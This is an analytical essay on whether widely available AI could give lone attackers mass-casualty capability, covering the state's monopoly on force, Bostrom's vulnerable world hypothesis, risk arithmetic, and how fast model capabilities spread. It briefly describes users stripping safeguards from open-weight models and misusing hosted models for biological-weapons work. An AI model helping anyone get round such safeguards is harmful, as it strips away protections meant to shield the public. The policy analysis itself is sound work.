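# Could Widely Available AI Give Individuals Destructive Power, and Can AI Defences Keep Up?

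## The state's monopoly on force and what cheap weapons do to it

A state has a monopoly on force when it successfully claims to be the only legitimate user of physical force in its territory. This monopoly has been easier to maintain because hardly anyone outside a government has been able to do physical harm on a large scale. Since about 2000, some technologists and legal scholars have argued that cheap technology is changing this, and their latest concern is artificial intelligence (AI). They reason that if anyone can consult an AI with the skills of a weapons scientist or a professional hacker, a non-state actor (an individual or group that acts without a government's authority) could do damage that only armies have done until now. Police forces, health services and software companies can also use AI for defence, but experts disagree about whether these defenders can keep up. If they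 cannot, governments may have to decide who gets to build or use powerful AI.

### Weber's definition and Hobbes's reason

In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) defined a state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a given territory. He defined the state by its use of force rather than by its aims. Other people may use force only as far as the state permits, as when a shopkeeper fights off a robber. This arrangement is fairly modern. Weber notes that all sorts of institutions, beginning with the kin group, once treated the use of force as normal.

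A state can meet this definition even if private people are able to kill. Thomas Hobbes assumed in *Leviathan* (1651) that they are. The weakest person, he wrote, can kill the strongest, by secret plotting or by joining with others. Hobbes argued that people who are equally dangerous have equal hopes of getting what they want, so they compete, and since each has reason to fear the rest, it is sensible to strike first. He called this condition war, even on days when nobody fights, because nobody is assured that the peace will last. Farming, trade and building suffer because people can't count on keeping the results.

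Hobbes's solution is a bargain in which each person gives up the right to use force at will, provided that the others do the same, and a common power frightens them all into keeping their word. The fear is essential because, in his view, nothing is easier to break than a promise. He says the purpose of the bargain is to secure each person's life. A government that cannot provide that security has failed at the one thing its subjects wanted from it, and the modern argument about technology starts from this point.

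The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky recently restated this idea in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He writes that the point of a monopoly on violence is to limit violence to a short list of known sources, so that an ordinary person can avoid it by learning their rules. He grants that the rules may be unjust.

### What keeps the monopoly standing

The state's monopoly on force holds in practice because serious force is expensive, the authorities can usually find an attacker, and the prospect of punishment deters most people.

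Weber stressed that holding a territory by force is expensive because it takes material goods. He traced the modern state to monarchs who took the means of war, administration and finance from the nobles and others who had owned them privately. Soldiers in such a state fight with the ruler's weapons and eat the ruler's food, so anyone who wants to compete with the ruler has to pay for an army.

The other two conditions depend on each other, since a threat of punishment does little to deter someone who expects to stay hidden. Benjamin Wittes (2010), in *Innovation's Darker Future*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, argued that both weaken when anyone with a home computer or a laboratory bench could be an attacker. The victim state may be unable to tell whether it was attacked by another government, a political group, a criminal gang or one individual.

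Still, a state can go a long time without meeting all three conditions in every case. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, killed three people with homemade bombs in a 17-year campaign before the FBI caught him. His weapons were cheap, nobody could find him and the threat of prison did not stop him. He remained a wanted criminal throughout, and American government carried on as before, in large part because he had few victims.

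### Dynamite, which states survived

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867. It was much stronger than gunpowder, fairly safe to carry and sold to mines and quarries. From about 1880 to 1910, revolutionaries in Europe and America used it against governments, employers and sometimes passers-by. According to Persuasion's *Our New Age of American Terror*, the anarchists among them wanted to eradicate the state through disorder that they hoped would inspire the masses, rather than take it over by election or socialist revolution.

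The best-known American case is the Haymarket bomb in Chicago in May 1886. According to a note introducing the *Address of August Spies*, 350,000 workers had struck for an eight-hour day, about 3,000 people had gathered in Haymarket Square, and 180 police arrived as the last speaker was finishing. Somebody threw a dynamite bomb at the police, and seven officers died from the blast and the shooting that followed. Nobody ever established who threw it, but a court convicted eight anarchists, largely for what they had said and printed. Illinois hanged four of them in 1887, including Spies and Albert Parsons, and in 1893 a new governor pardoned the three who were still in prison.

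Attackers elsewhere killed heads of state. Russian revolutionaries killed Tsar Alexander II with a bomb in 1881. Anarchists used a knife or a revolver, not a bomb, to kill President Carnot of France in 1894, King Umberto of Italy in 1900 and President McKinley of the United States in 1901. Each of these countries had a new head of state within days.

Of the three conditions, expense had plainly failed, and deterrence worked badly on the most committed attackers. Carnot's killer struck after France had already guillotined several anarchist bombers. Governments partly compensated with policing. Britain made it a crime in 1883 to possess explosives without a lawful explanation, France restricted the anarchist press, and in 1898 European governments met in Rome to coordinate against anarchists. The uprising that anarchists hoped for never came. Yudkowsky argues more generally in *Only Law Can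 Prevent Extinction* that factions which turn to terror tend to lose the public's sympathy and then be defeated.

The dynamite years are good evidence that a state can live with cheap explosives and attackers it cannot deter. But the worst dynamite attacks killed a few dozen people, so those years provide little evidence about a weapon that would let the same attackers kill a hundred thousand.

### Nuclear weapons, which only states have acquired

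When the atomic bomb arrived in 1945, some people at first expected it to be cheap. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published that October, George Orwell recalled a rumour from before Hiroshima that once physicists had split the atom, any lone lunatic in a laboratory could blow up civilisation. He wrote that if this had been true, the state's power over the individual would have been greatly weakened. What mattered most to the public was therefore how hard the bomb was to make, and it seemed that only three or four countries could make it. The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945) put the cost of the bomb, together with nine days of war, at $2 billion.

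Orwell concluded from the history of weapons that the state gains power when the dominant weapon is costly or difficult to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. His examples of the first kind were tanks, battleships and bombers, and of the second, muskets, rifles and hand grenades. He thought an atomic bomb as easy to make as a bicycle might have returned the world to barbarism, or might have ended the centralised police state. But he feared a world of a few super-states that nobody could overthrow.

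Eighty years later, nine states have nuclear weapons, and no non-state actor, as far as anyone knows, has built or bought one. This is partly because the materials are rare and hard to process, and partly because governments worked to stop the weapons from spreading. Wittes points out that the United States controlled both the materials and the information from the beginning, and Yudkowsky recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union, despite their hatred of each other, cooperated on many parts of an international system against the spread of the bomb. Finding and deterring lone attackers has played a comparatively small role, since almost nobody has come close to getting a weapon. If a technology had no such bottleneck, prevention would depend entirely on the police.

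### From Joy to "omniviolence"

Bill Joy, a computer scientist who co-founded Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that such technologies were on their way. Nuclear weapons had required raw materials that were effectively unavailable and information that governments guarded, while chemical and biological weapons had tended to need large programmes. Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither large facilities nor rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" to describe the danger. He also warned that an organism or machine that copies itself, unlike a bomb that explodes once, can go on multiplying after its maker has lost control of it.

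Joy was an insider, and John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, replying to him in *The Invisible Future*, compare him to Einstein and Oppenheimer, who warned about nuclear technology but did not oppose science. His timing, however, has held up poorly. In the twenty-six years since his essay, no individual has carried out anything like the destruction he described. This suggests that published knowledge was never enough by itself, and that people still needed skill, patience, equipment and money.

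Wittes treated the worry as a problem for constitutional law. The United States had made the possession of firearms a right but kept nuclear weapons entirely for the government. The newer technologies fit neither precedent well. Scientists developed them openly for peaceful purposes, the materials are neither scarce nor expensive, and the harmful uses are hard to separate from the beneficial ones. He compared the possible outcome to billions of people carrying nuclear weapons in their pockets, and called this only a slight exaggeration.

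Wittes then wrote a book on the subject with the Harvard law professor Gabriella Blum. *The Future of Violence* (Wittes and Blum, 2015) covers networked computers, biotechnology and robotics, and argues that governments which can no longer protect people from harm will lose their legitimacy. In a summary for the website Lawfare, Wittes and Blum describe a world of "many-to-many threats and defenses", in which anyone can attack anyone from anywhere and borders no longer mark the limits of a state's vulnerability or authority. They ask what happens to the Enlightenment bargain, in which people give up some liberty in exchange for protection, if the state cannot protect them.

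In *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (Nautilus, 2019), Phil Torres, a scholar of global catastrophic risks, took the word "omniviolence" from the political scientist Daniel Deudney. It means a fall in the ratio of killers to killed, so that fewer and fewer attackers can kill more and more people. Torres found it hard to see why this would not make the system of states obsolete. He mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that only universal surveillance could prevent the worst, and proposed rule by a fair-minded superintelligent machine, an idea he himself called fantastical. He also allowed that technology may empower people less than he expects, and that weapons may lag behind defences.

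### More harm without less authority

This literature conflates the claim that individuals can do more harm than before with the claim that states therefore lose their authority. Much of the evidence that Joy, Wittes, Blum and Torres offer concerns harm, and the claim about authority needs its own argument.

One reason to doubt that step is that Weber defined the state by its monopoly on *legitimate* force. A murderer breaks the law but doesn't claim the authority to make it, and neighbours who fear him usually want more police. A militia that collects taxes and runs its own courts challenges the state much more directly, even if it kills fewer people. The killer-to-killed ratio measures how deadly an attacker is, but not whether anyone would rather obey him than the state.

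States can also use the new tools. Cameron Pringle, an American air force officer who reviewed Wittes and Blum's *The Future of Violence* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, observed that technology may super-empower states much as it does individuals, and that people who fear their fellow citizens may become more tolerant of a powerful police. He still thought Wittes and Blum had shown the balance moving dramatically towards the individual.

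According to Kathryn Urban in American University's *Book Review*, Wittes and Blum expect the state to remain a primary actor in security. She says they want to give it greater powers of surveillance and to make manufacturers build in safety features and accept liability for faulty software. One of their examples is the Roman road network, which served bandits as well as travellers until Rome sent out patrols. Another is airport screening, which is intrusive but leaves people freer to fly. Reason's *Is That a Nuke in Your Pocket*, a sceptical review, sums up their advice as a call to worry less about "Big Brother" and more about "Little Brothers". On that reading, greater power for individuals could well lead to a stronger state and some loss of liberty.

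In his 2010 paper, Wittes predicted that the American government would lose a different monopoly, the one over security policy, because the people best placed to defend against the new threats work in private companies and universities. A government can share the work of defence with them, as it already does in computer security, and still be the only body with the right to arrest people.

The legal scholar Richard Sherwin (2022) disagrees with the separation. He sees the regular mass shootings in the United States as a sign that the state's sovereign authority is unravelling, and connects them with the rise of private militias. The militias are his stronger evidence, because an armed movement can dispute the state's right to rule. Shootings by individuals have gone on for decades, yet most Americans still obey the courts, police and tax offices.

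The separation has a limit, which follows from Hobbes's argument. If people accept the state because it protects their lives, a government that repeatedly failed to prevent attacks with thousands of victims would eventually give them reason to seek protection elsewhere. No modern state has repeatedly failed to stop individuals from carrying out attacks on that scale, so nobody knows how much failure people would tolerate. Short of that limit, the damage would be the deaths and whatever freedoms people gave up to prevent more.

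### How AI enters the argument

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a company that builds and sells AI models, applied Joy's argument to AI. He argues that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that the public has been protected because only a small number of highly trained people have the ability. In his account, a person who can rent an expert AI model no longer needs the training. This would fix the weak point in Joy's essay, because the model could supply the practical guidance that published knowledge leaves out, though not the materials or equipment.

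Orwell asked how hard the atomic bomb is to make. For AI, the answer depends on whether someone is building a model or copying one. Building a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes a fortune in specialised chips, which is why some people, including Yudkowsky, want governments to control the chips. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing. Most frontier developers keep their models on their own computers and sell access, but some models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify their numerical parameters.

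Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task with AI, compared with other available tools. If someone had a 2% chance of success with a search engine and has a 3% chance with an AI model, the uplift is one percentage point, however expert the model's answers look. Amodei reports that sceptics in 2023 objected that everything dangerous was already on Google. He thinks this was wrong then and is more wrong now.

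Developers use safeguards to stop their models from helping with harmful tasks. They train models to refuse such requests, and some add a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks dangerous answers. Amodei says Anthropic's classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models, and he worries that competitors will leave them out to save money. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take the model back.

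Whether any of this leads to more successful attacks depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed relative to what a defender must spend to prevent it. Orwell allowed for this in 1945, when he wrote that a simple weapon strengthens the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". Amodei thinks attackers have the advantage in biology, because a disease spreads by itself while vaccines and treatment take organising. He is more hopeful about hacking, where defenders might match or even overtake attackers if they invest enough.

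## How rare malice becomes a likely catastrophe

Orwell's rumour of a lone lunatic who could blow up civilisation turned out to be false. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would have happened if it had been true. He argues that a few malicious people are enough to cause a catastrophe once the means are widely available. His paper is about technology in general, and Amodei makes much the same argument about AI.

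### If the bomb had been easy to make

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In Bostrom's alternative history, "easy nukes", Szilard realises that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He wants to keep this secret, but he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. The American government could ban physics outside a few guarded laboratories, but the students and professors it shut out would wonder why, and some would work out the reason. Sooner or later someone would boast about the answer or publish it on principle, and scientists abroad would find it for themselves.

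Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists, people with a grudge and people who are just curious would then destroy many cities. In the version he calls optimistic, governments regain control by confiscating glass and batteries, raiding homes and executing offenders on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build any more of them.

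Nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make, but nobody could have been sure of that in advance. The scientist Michael Nielsen calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that the energy released by a one-kilotonne nuclear explosion would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. The bomb is expensive because of the material it needs, which Bostrom regards as luck.

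### The apocalyptic residual

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which resembles the present, states have only a limited capacity for preventive policing, which means using monitoring and intervention to stop attacks before they happen. States also have no reliable way to ensure that they cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People have a wide range of motives, and a few, the apocalyptic residual, would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it.

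He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting more than a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half of that 15%. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

A Type-1 vulnerability is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would probably devastate civilisation by default. The easier an attack is, the less damage each one has to do for the technology to qualify. If anyone could make a thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, that would certainly qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky, low-yield device, Bostrom thinks it might not, since most cities would probably survive. But if those five people could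 spend the year making a disease that killed billions from a single release, he thinks it would, because one success anywhere would be enough to devastate civilisation.

Fifteen per cent of eight billion people is about 1.2 billion, so attacks that each killed a million people would have to succeed about 1,200 times to reach Bostrom's threshold. The attackers wouldn't need to know each other or share a cause, so police could not prevent that death toll by breaking up one organisation.

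Bostrom expects so many attackers because human character varies enormously. He thinks that for any act, however cruel or self-defeating, some fraction of people would choose it, and that the first attack would give others the idea. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would attack whatever the punishment, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. He offers no measurement of this figure.

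There is better evidence that such people exist than of how many there are. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, complained that researchers had written much about dangerous tools but neglected the people who might use them. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat* lists apocalyptic religion, despair about the environment and a wish to end all suffering as possible reasons for wanting to destroy humanity. Its main example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent in 1995 and also looked for a machine that could cause earthquakes. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, conclude that several violent groups have shown an interest in harm on this scale, but that their ambitions have vastly exceeded their abilities.

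### Skill and malice in the same person

Amodei suspects that this gap exists partly because the people most able to commit mass murder are less likely than others to want to. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined temperament, and so has a lot to lose. Kaczynski and Bruce Ivins were among the exceptions, and they became famous partly because they were so unusual. Ivins was an American biodefence researcher who, Amodei writes, seems to have been behind the deadly anthrax letters of 2001.

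An AI that could guide an untrained person through the whole task would break this correlation. Amodei worries about the "disturbed loner" who wants to kill many people but lacks the discipline or training to do it. At present such people would need years of study, which few would finish and which might give them something to live for.

Many known terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against Amodei's claim that skilled people are the least likely to attempt an attack. He replies that this is a selection effect. When an attack takes a lot of skill, the people who succeed will be skilled, even if skilled people rarely try. He adds that school shootings, which take little ability, are committed by people with little ability. The reply is sound, but his claim still rests mostly on plausibility, because a list of successful terrorists doesn't show how many unskilled people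 wanted to carry out such attacks.

AI has not yet clearly given malicious individuals the means to cause a catastrophe. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) judged that AI did not so far appear to let individuals or small groups threaten a society's survival. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found it difficult to assess how much material barriers still hold back would-be biological and chemical attackers.

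### The arithmetic

A short formula combines Bostrom's argument with Amodei's. Let N be the number of people able to carry out a certain kind of attack, p the chance that any one of them attempts it in a given year, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. Each person's chance of a successful attack that year is p × s. If they all act independently, the chance that nobody succeeds is (1 − ps) multiplied by itself N times, which is almost exactly exp(−Nps) when ps is small. The chance of at least one success in a year is therefore about

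1 − exp(−Nps)

The product Nps is the average number of successes to expect each year.

Suppose, for illustration, that a million people are able to attack, each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, and one attempt in ten succeeds. There would be an average of one attempt a year and one success every ten years. The chance of at least one success would be about 9.5% in a single year and 63% over ten years, even though almost none of the people able to attack would ever try.

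If AI makes ten times as many people able to carry out an attack and changes nothing else, the chance in a single year rises to 63%. Amodei's argument implies that p would change too. Suppose skilled people are now ten times less likely than everybody else to attempt an attack, and AI then gives the skill to nine million ordinary people. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Invented case | Successes expected per year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance in ten years |
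|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million able people, p = 1 in 1 million, s = 0.1 | 0.10 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10 million able people, same p and s | 1.00 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 million skilled people, p = 1 in 10 million, s = 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| The same skilled people plus 9 million newcomers with p = 1 in 1 million, s = 0.1 | 0.91 | 60% | over 99.9% |
| The same skilled people plus 9 million newcomers with p = 1 in 1 million, s = 0.01 | 0.10 | 9.5% | 63% |

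If ten times as many people become able to attempt an attack, and the newcomers are as competent as the experts, the expected number of successful attacks is multiplied by 91, because the newcomers are also more willing to attack. If only one in a hundred of the newcomers' attempts succeeds, the expected number rises tenfold. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether AI makes beginners as competent as experts or only able to make an attempt.

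The physician John Sotos published an earlier model of this kind in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) to estimate how long technological civilisations last. He assumed that every person or group able to end civilisation has the same chance of doing so each year, and found that the median survival time in years is about 0.7 divided by the product of that chance and the number of such people or groups. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) applied the model to 180,000 people, roughly the number who had published at least five articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. With a yearly chance of one in a million for each person, the median survival time was 3.8 years.

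That result looks too gloomy, because with those inputs civilisation would have had only about a 14% chance of lasting from 2015 until now. Probably most of these scientists couldn't destroy civilisation, or each one's yearly chance of doing so is well below one in a million. Sotos himself counts only people who can both make a weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale.

A model's estimate of the time to catastrophe depends as much on the endpoint it uses as on its inputs. Sotos describes an earlier model in which ten billion people each had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a disease that killed about half of the population. That model let the population regrow between attacks and gave an average of 8,000 years before extinction, while Sotos's own model stops at the first successful attack.

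Luca Righetti of GovAI, a research organisation, tried to fill in such a formula with realistic estimates for one danger, a lone attacker who starts an epidemic (*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, 2025). Drawing on case studies, interviews and forecasts, he estimated that about 89,000 people could now engineer a suitable virus, and that a hypothetical AI able to teach laboratory skills and help plan an attack would raise the number to 981,000. He estimated that this AI would raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1% if nobody took further precautions, with a range of 0.15% to 13% for the higher figure. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their median estimates were 0.1% without such an AI and 0.6% with it.

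Righetti assumed that specialists attempt attacks more often than other able people, which runs against Amodei's correlation. He put the rate at about 0.3 attempts a year per million able people with laboratory doctorates in biology, but only 0.01 per million for able people without a science degree. Both could be right if specialists are less inclined to kill but much more likely to think of using disease as a weapon. Righetti also expected AI to double the attempt rate among people without such doctorates. Even with that doubling, eleven times as many able people produce only about seven times the risk in his model.

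All these models assume that people decide independently, which is doubtful. Amodei notes that murderers copy each other, and that in America serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s while mass shootings became more common later, though no new technology explains the change. If attackers imitate each other, p could stay near zero for years and then jump. Uncertainty about p also lowers the risk if the average stays the same. If p is equally likely to be zero or two in a million, its average is still one in a million, but with the other numbers from the starting example, the ten-year risk is 43%, compared with 63% when p is certainly one in a million.

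### Why halving the residual might hardly help

Bostrom argues that reducing the number of malicious people, for example through better mental health care or by countering extremist movements, would do little against a Type-1 vulnerability. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%.

Bostrom's reason is that nobody knows how destructive the next dangerous technology will be. If one user could kill everybody, a residual of one person would be enough for disaster. A weaker technology might need a thousand users. He proposes treating each tenfold range for the number of users needed as roughly equally likely (a log-uniform distribution), so the number is as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100.

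Suppose the number needed for a disaster is between 1 and 1,000, with each order of magnitude equally likely, and the residual has 1,000 members. Cutting the residual to 500 prevents disaster only if the number needed is above 500. The range from 500 to 1,000 spans log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, orders of magnitude out of three, so the probability of disaster falls by 0.30/3, or 10%. For a range of k orders of magnitude, the reduction is 0.30/k, so six orders of magnitude give 5%.

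This calculation starts from a residual large enough to make disaster certain. If the residual had about 32 members, halfway along the same logarithmic range, the initial risk would be 50%. Halving the residual would still reduce the risk by ten percentage points, but that would be a fifth of the initial risk rather than a tenth.

Under the yearly formula, halving p helps more while the risk is low. In the starting example, it cuts the chance of a success from 9.5% to 4.9% in one year and from 63% to 39% in ten, but only from 99% to 92% in fifty. So Bostrom's figure is right when everyone already has the dangerous technology and disaster is close to certain. If the risk is near Righetti's estimate of 1% a year, halving the number of people who would attempt an attack nearly halves the yearly risk.

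Bostrom similarly concedes that screening job applicants could make a real difference in the early years of a technology, when only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory can use it. Screening applicants to those laboratories could also allow more time for other measures.

### Why there is so little terrorism

David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says the first question about terrorism is "why there is so little of it". He argues in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to commit terrorism and have other things to do, while those who do want to seldom have the expertise and resources for a biological attack. American universities produce nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to the article. Yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American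 history is still the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that having the skills for an attack doesn't necessarily make someone want to carry one out.

This record limits how high p can be among experts, but only loosely. By a rough statistical rule, if something has happened zero times in n trials, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n. If American universities have trained 10,000 such biologists a year since 2001, those graduates have had a combined 3.25 million person-years, or about that, in which to start an epidemic, and as far as anyone knows, none has. The true rate could therefore still be nearly one successful attack per million biologists per year. The rate in the starting example was a tenth of that. Many of these graduates also lack the particular skills required, which makes the record even weaker evidence.

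The record contains even less evidence about people without the skill, since they have never had the choice. But Manheim's question applies to them too, to some extent. Transformer asks whether the typical American mass shooter, a man in his thirties with no special expertise, would choose a biological weapon over a gun if he could. Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is this gap between what AI makes possible and what violent people want. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many killers. It might also take months even with an AI's help, and most disturbed people may not have the patience.

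He replies that this offers little protection, because motives can change for no clear reason and organised terrorists can be patient, as the September 11 hijackers were. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he expects a serious risk over several years if millions of people are able to carry one out.

If only one would-be attacker in ten had the patience to persevere, p would fall tenfold, and the yearly risk in the starting example would drop from 9.5% to 1%. That reduction may not last. Amodei expects future AI to order materials, direct experiments and work on its own for weeks, which would leave the attacker fewer tedious steps. The attacker would still have to do the physical work unless robots or hired laboratories could do it.

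Bostrom's one in a million is a share of the population, while p is a yearly rate. If each member of the residual made an attempt only once in twenty years, p would be one in twenty million, and the yearly risk in the starting example would be 0.5%.

### Whether small attacks would give warning

Even if attackers do appear, governments may have time to react. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that AI will make biological terrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective. Most such terrorists have been very bad at it, and the median death toll among the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. Early help from AI would therefore look like an attack that kills two people instead of one. Alexander thinks the public hates to prepare for a disaster but is eager to act after the first small one, so he expects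 the government to panic at that point and ban whatever made the attack possible.

The strongest counterargument, which Alexander raises himself, is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attempt in the interval between slightly useful AI and extremely useful AI. If that interval lasts two years, a variant of the same formula gives an 18% chance of at least one attempt when attempts happen once every ten years on average, and an 86% chance when they happen once a year. But Alexander thinks AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking will alarm the public anyway.

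The outcome also depends on whether damage grows gradually. A contagious disease may die out after a few cases or spread around the world, with little in between. Righetti estimated that about one attack in five would cause an epidemic, killing perhaps 2.5 million people. On that estimate, the first attack has an 80% chance of failing to spread, and could then serve as a warning if somebody noticed it, but a 20% chance of millions of deaths is still a large risk.

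A warning is useful only if governments can still act on it. They could order companies to restrict models that run on the companies' own computers, but they could not recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. A ban at that point might only keep the next, more capable model from spreading.

### Hanson's and Nielsen's criticisms

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive, as the whole argument assumes. In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing this trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs or hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person acting alone could kill no more people than one could have 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared historical weapons and found that the deadliest needed large support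 teams and that there was no strong trend in the damage small actors do.

This is good evidence against the idea that individuals have been growing steadily more dangerous, but much weaker evidence about a sudden change. A chart of small-group violence up to 1945 would have looked the same even if easy nuclear weapons had been one discovery away. Amodei would also expect a flat record up to now, because he argues that scarce skill has been holding attackers back. But his argument would fit a rising record equally well, so neither record would support it, and his case has to rest on direct tests of what AI lets unskilled people do.

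Hanson also applies the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law". People can imagine extreme, unlikely scenarios caused by too much government as well as by too little, and he thinks it may be very hard to weigh them against each other. Bostrom's proposed remedies are far stronger preventive policing and global governance, and he admits that he says almost nothing about their drawbacks because they are already well known. Hanson thinks Bostrom should have looked for new drawbacks as carefully as he looked for new benefits. Bostrom can fairly answer that he never claimed to have settled whether the remedies are desirable overall.

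Nielsen takes the hypothesis more seriously than Hanson does, but doubts that anyone can test it in the usual way, because it covers every technology that people might ever invent. Even if one cheap invention wiped out humanity, that would not prove the outcome had been nearly inevitable. He contrasts the hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such a catastrophe remains extremely unlikely even without much stronger government. He says most people who work in technology assume a friendly world without arguing for it. He once believed in it too and now has doubts, but he is also very reluctant to accept the surveillance Bostrom describes.

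Nielsen argues that an easy route to total destruction could exist without nature having stumbled on it, contrary to what some people claim. He reasons that chance explores only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas someone who understands the science can search for the dangerous ones deliberately. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands under a thin protective coating. Fire would be almost unknown there, and the inhabitants would have no reason to fear it until they knew enough chemistry to start a fire that consumed everything. He has not checked the chemistry in detail, and the example shows only that a world could be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it.

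Nielsen points out that a technology's danger also depends on its surroundings. A germ that would cause a pandemic in one population may do little harm in another that is already immune, and fire is less of a threat to a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire service. Sotos likewise treats better defences as a way to reduce the number of people who can end civilisation. In the starting example, a defence that stopped nine out of ten otherwise successful attacks would lower the yearly risk from 9.5% to 1%, even if nobody's motives changed and everybody kept their AI.

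## How fast powerful AI reaches individuals

Even a defence that stops nine in ten attacks helps only if it is in place before attackers get the tool. How long defenders have to prepare depends on the diffusion lag, the time between a capability first appearing in a frontier model and almost anyone being able to use it. In 2026 measurements, the lag was about four months for general ability and four to seven months for hacking. That is enough time to fix a piece of software but far too little to rebuild physical infrastructure.

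### From the laboratory to a home computer

A new capability usually spreads in stages, and at each stage fewer people are able to stop someone from misusing it.

The narrowest kind of release is managed access, in which a developer gives a dangerous capability only to vetted users. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Anthropic has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and lets selected organisations use it for defensive security work. Because the model stays on the developer's computers, the developer can reject applicants, monitor requests and revoke access. The policy gives defenders a head start, but someone has to decide who counts as a defender. A large bank can easily prove that it has networks to protect, but a small hospital abroad or a volunteer who maintains free software may find it much harder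 to prove their need, and attackers could exploit their lack of preparation.

The next stage is paid public access. Almost anyone with a bank card can use the model, but the company still runs it and can refuse requests or close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a 2026 case in which Anthropic found that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic was able to ban and report the accounts, then use what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, only because the requests passed through its own system.

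Cheaper models follow, some from the same company and some from its competitors. A customer refused by one provider can try another, so the protection is only as good as the least careful company selling the capability. Paid access also helps competitors catch up through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a more advanced one. In a post for Anthropic, Amodei writes that distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. If he is right, managed access slows down competitors as well as criminals, because competitors have fewer outputs to train on.

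The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, stresses in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer permanently loses the power to monitor users or cut them off. Many people run open-weight models on rented computers. The hosting company could still refuse them, but they can move their copy elsewhere.

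The last stage is personal hardware, where people can run a model without anyone's permission. The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has, but smaller ones improve quickly. *Open-weight models*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, summarises the organisation's August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

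| Stage | Who runs the model | Who can refuse or monitor a user | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | The developer | The developer, which also vets users first | The developer |
| Paid public access | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Cheaper competing models | Several developers | Each developer, on its own service | Each developer, for its own model only |
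| Open weights on rented computers | A hosting company | The hosting company | Nobody, though a host can end its service |
| Open weights on personal hardware | The user | Nobody | Nobody |

A developer can skip stages by publishing a model's weights on the day it announces the model. That leaves only the time before the announcement for precautions.

### Measuring the lag

Researchers usually measure the lag by testing an open-weight model, finding the earlier closed model it matches, and counting the months between the two release dates.

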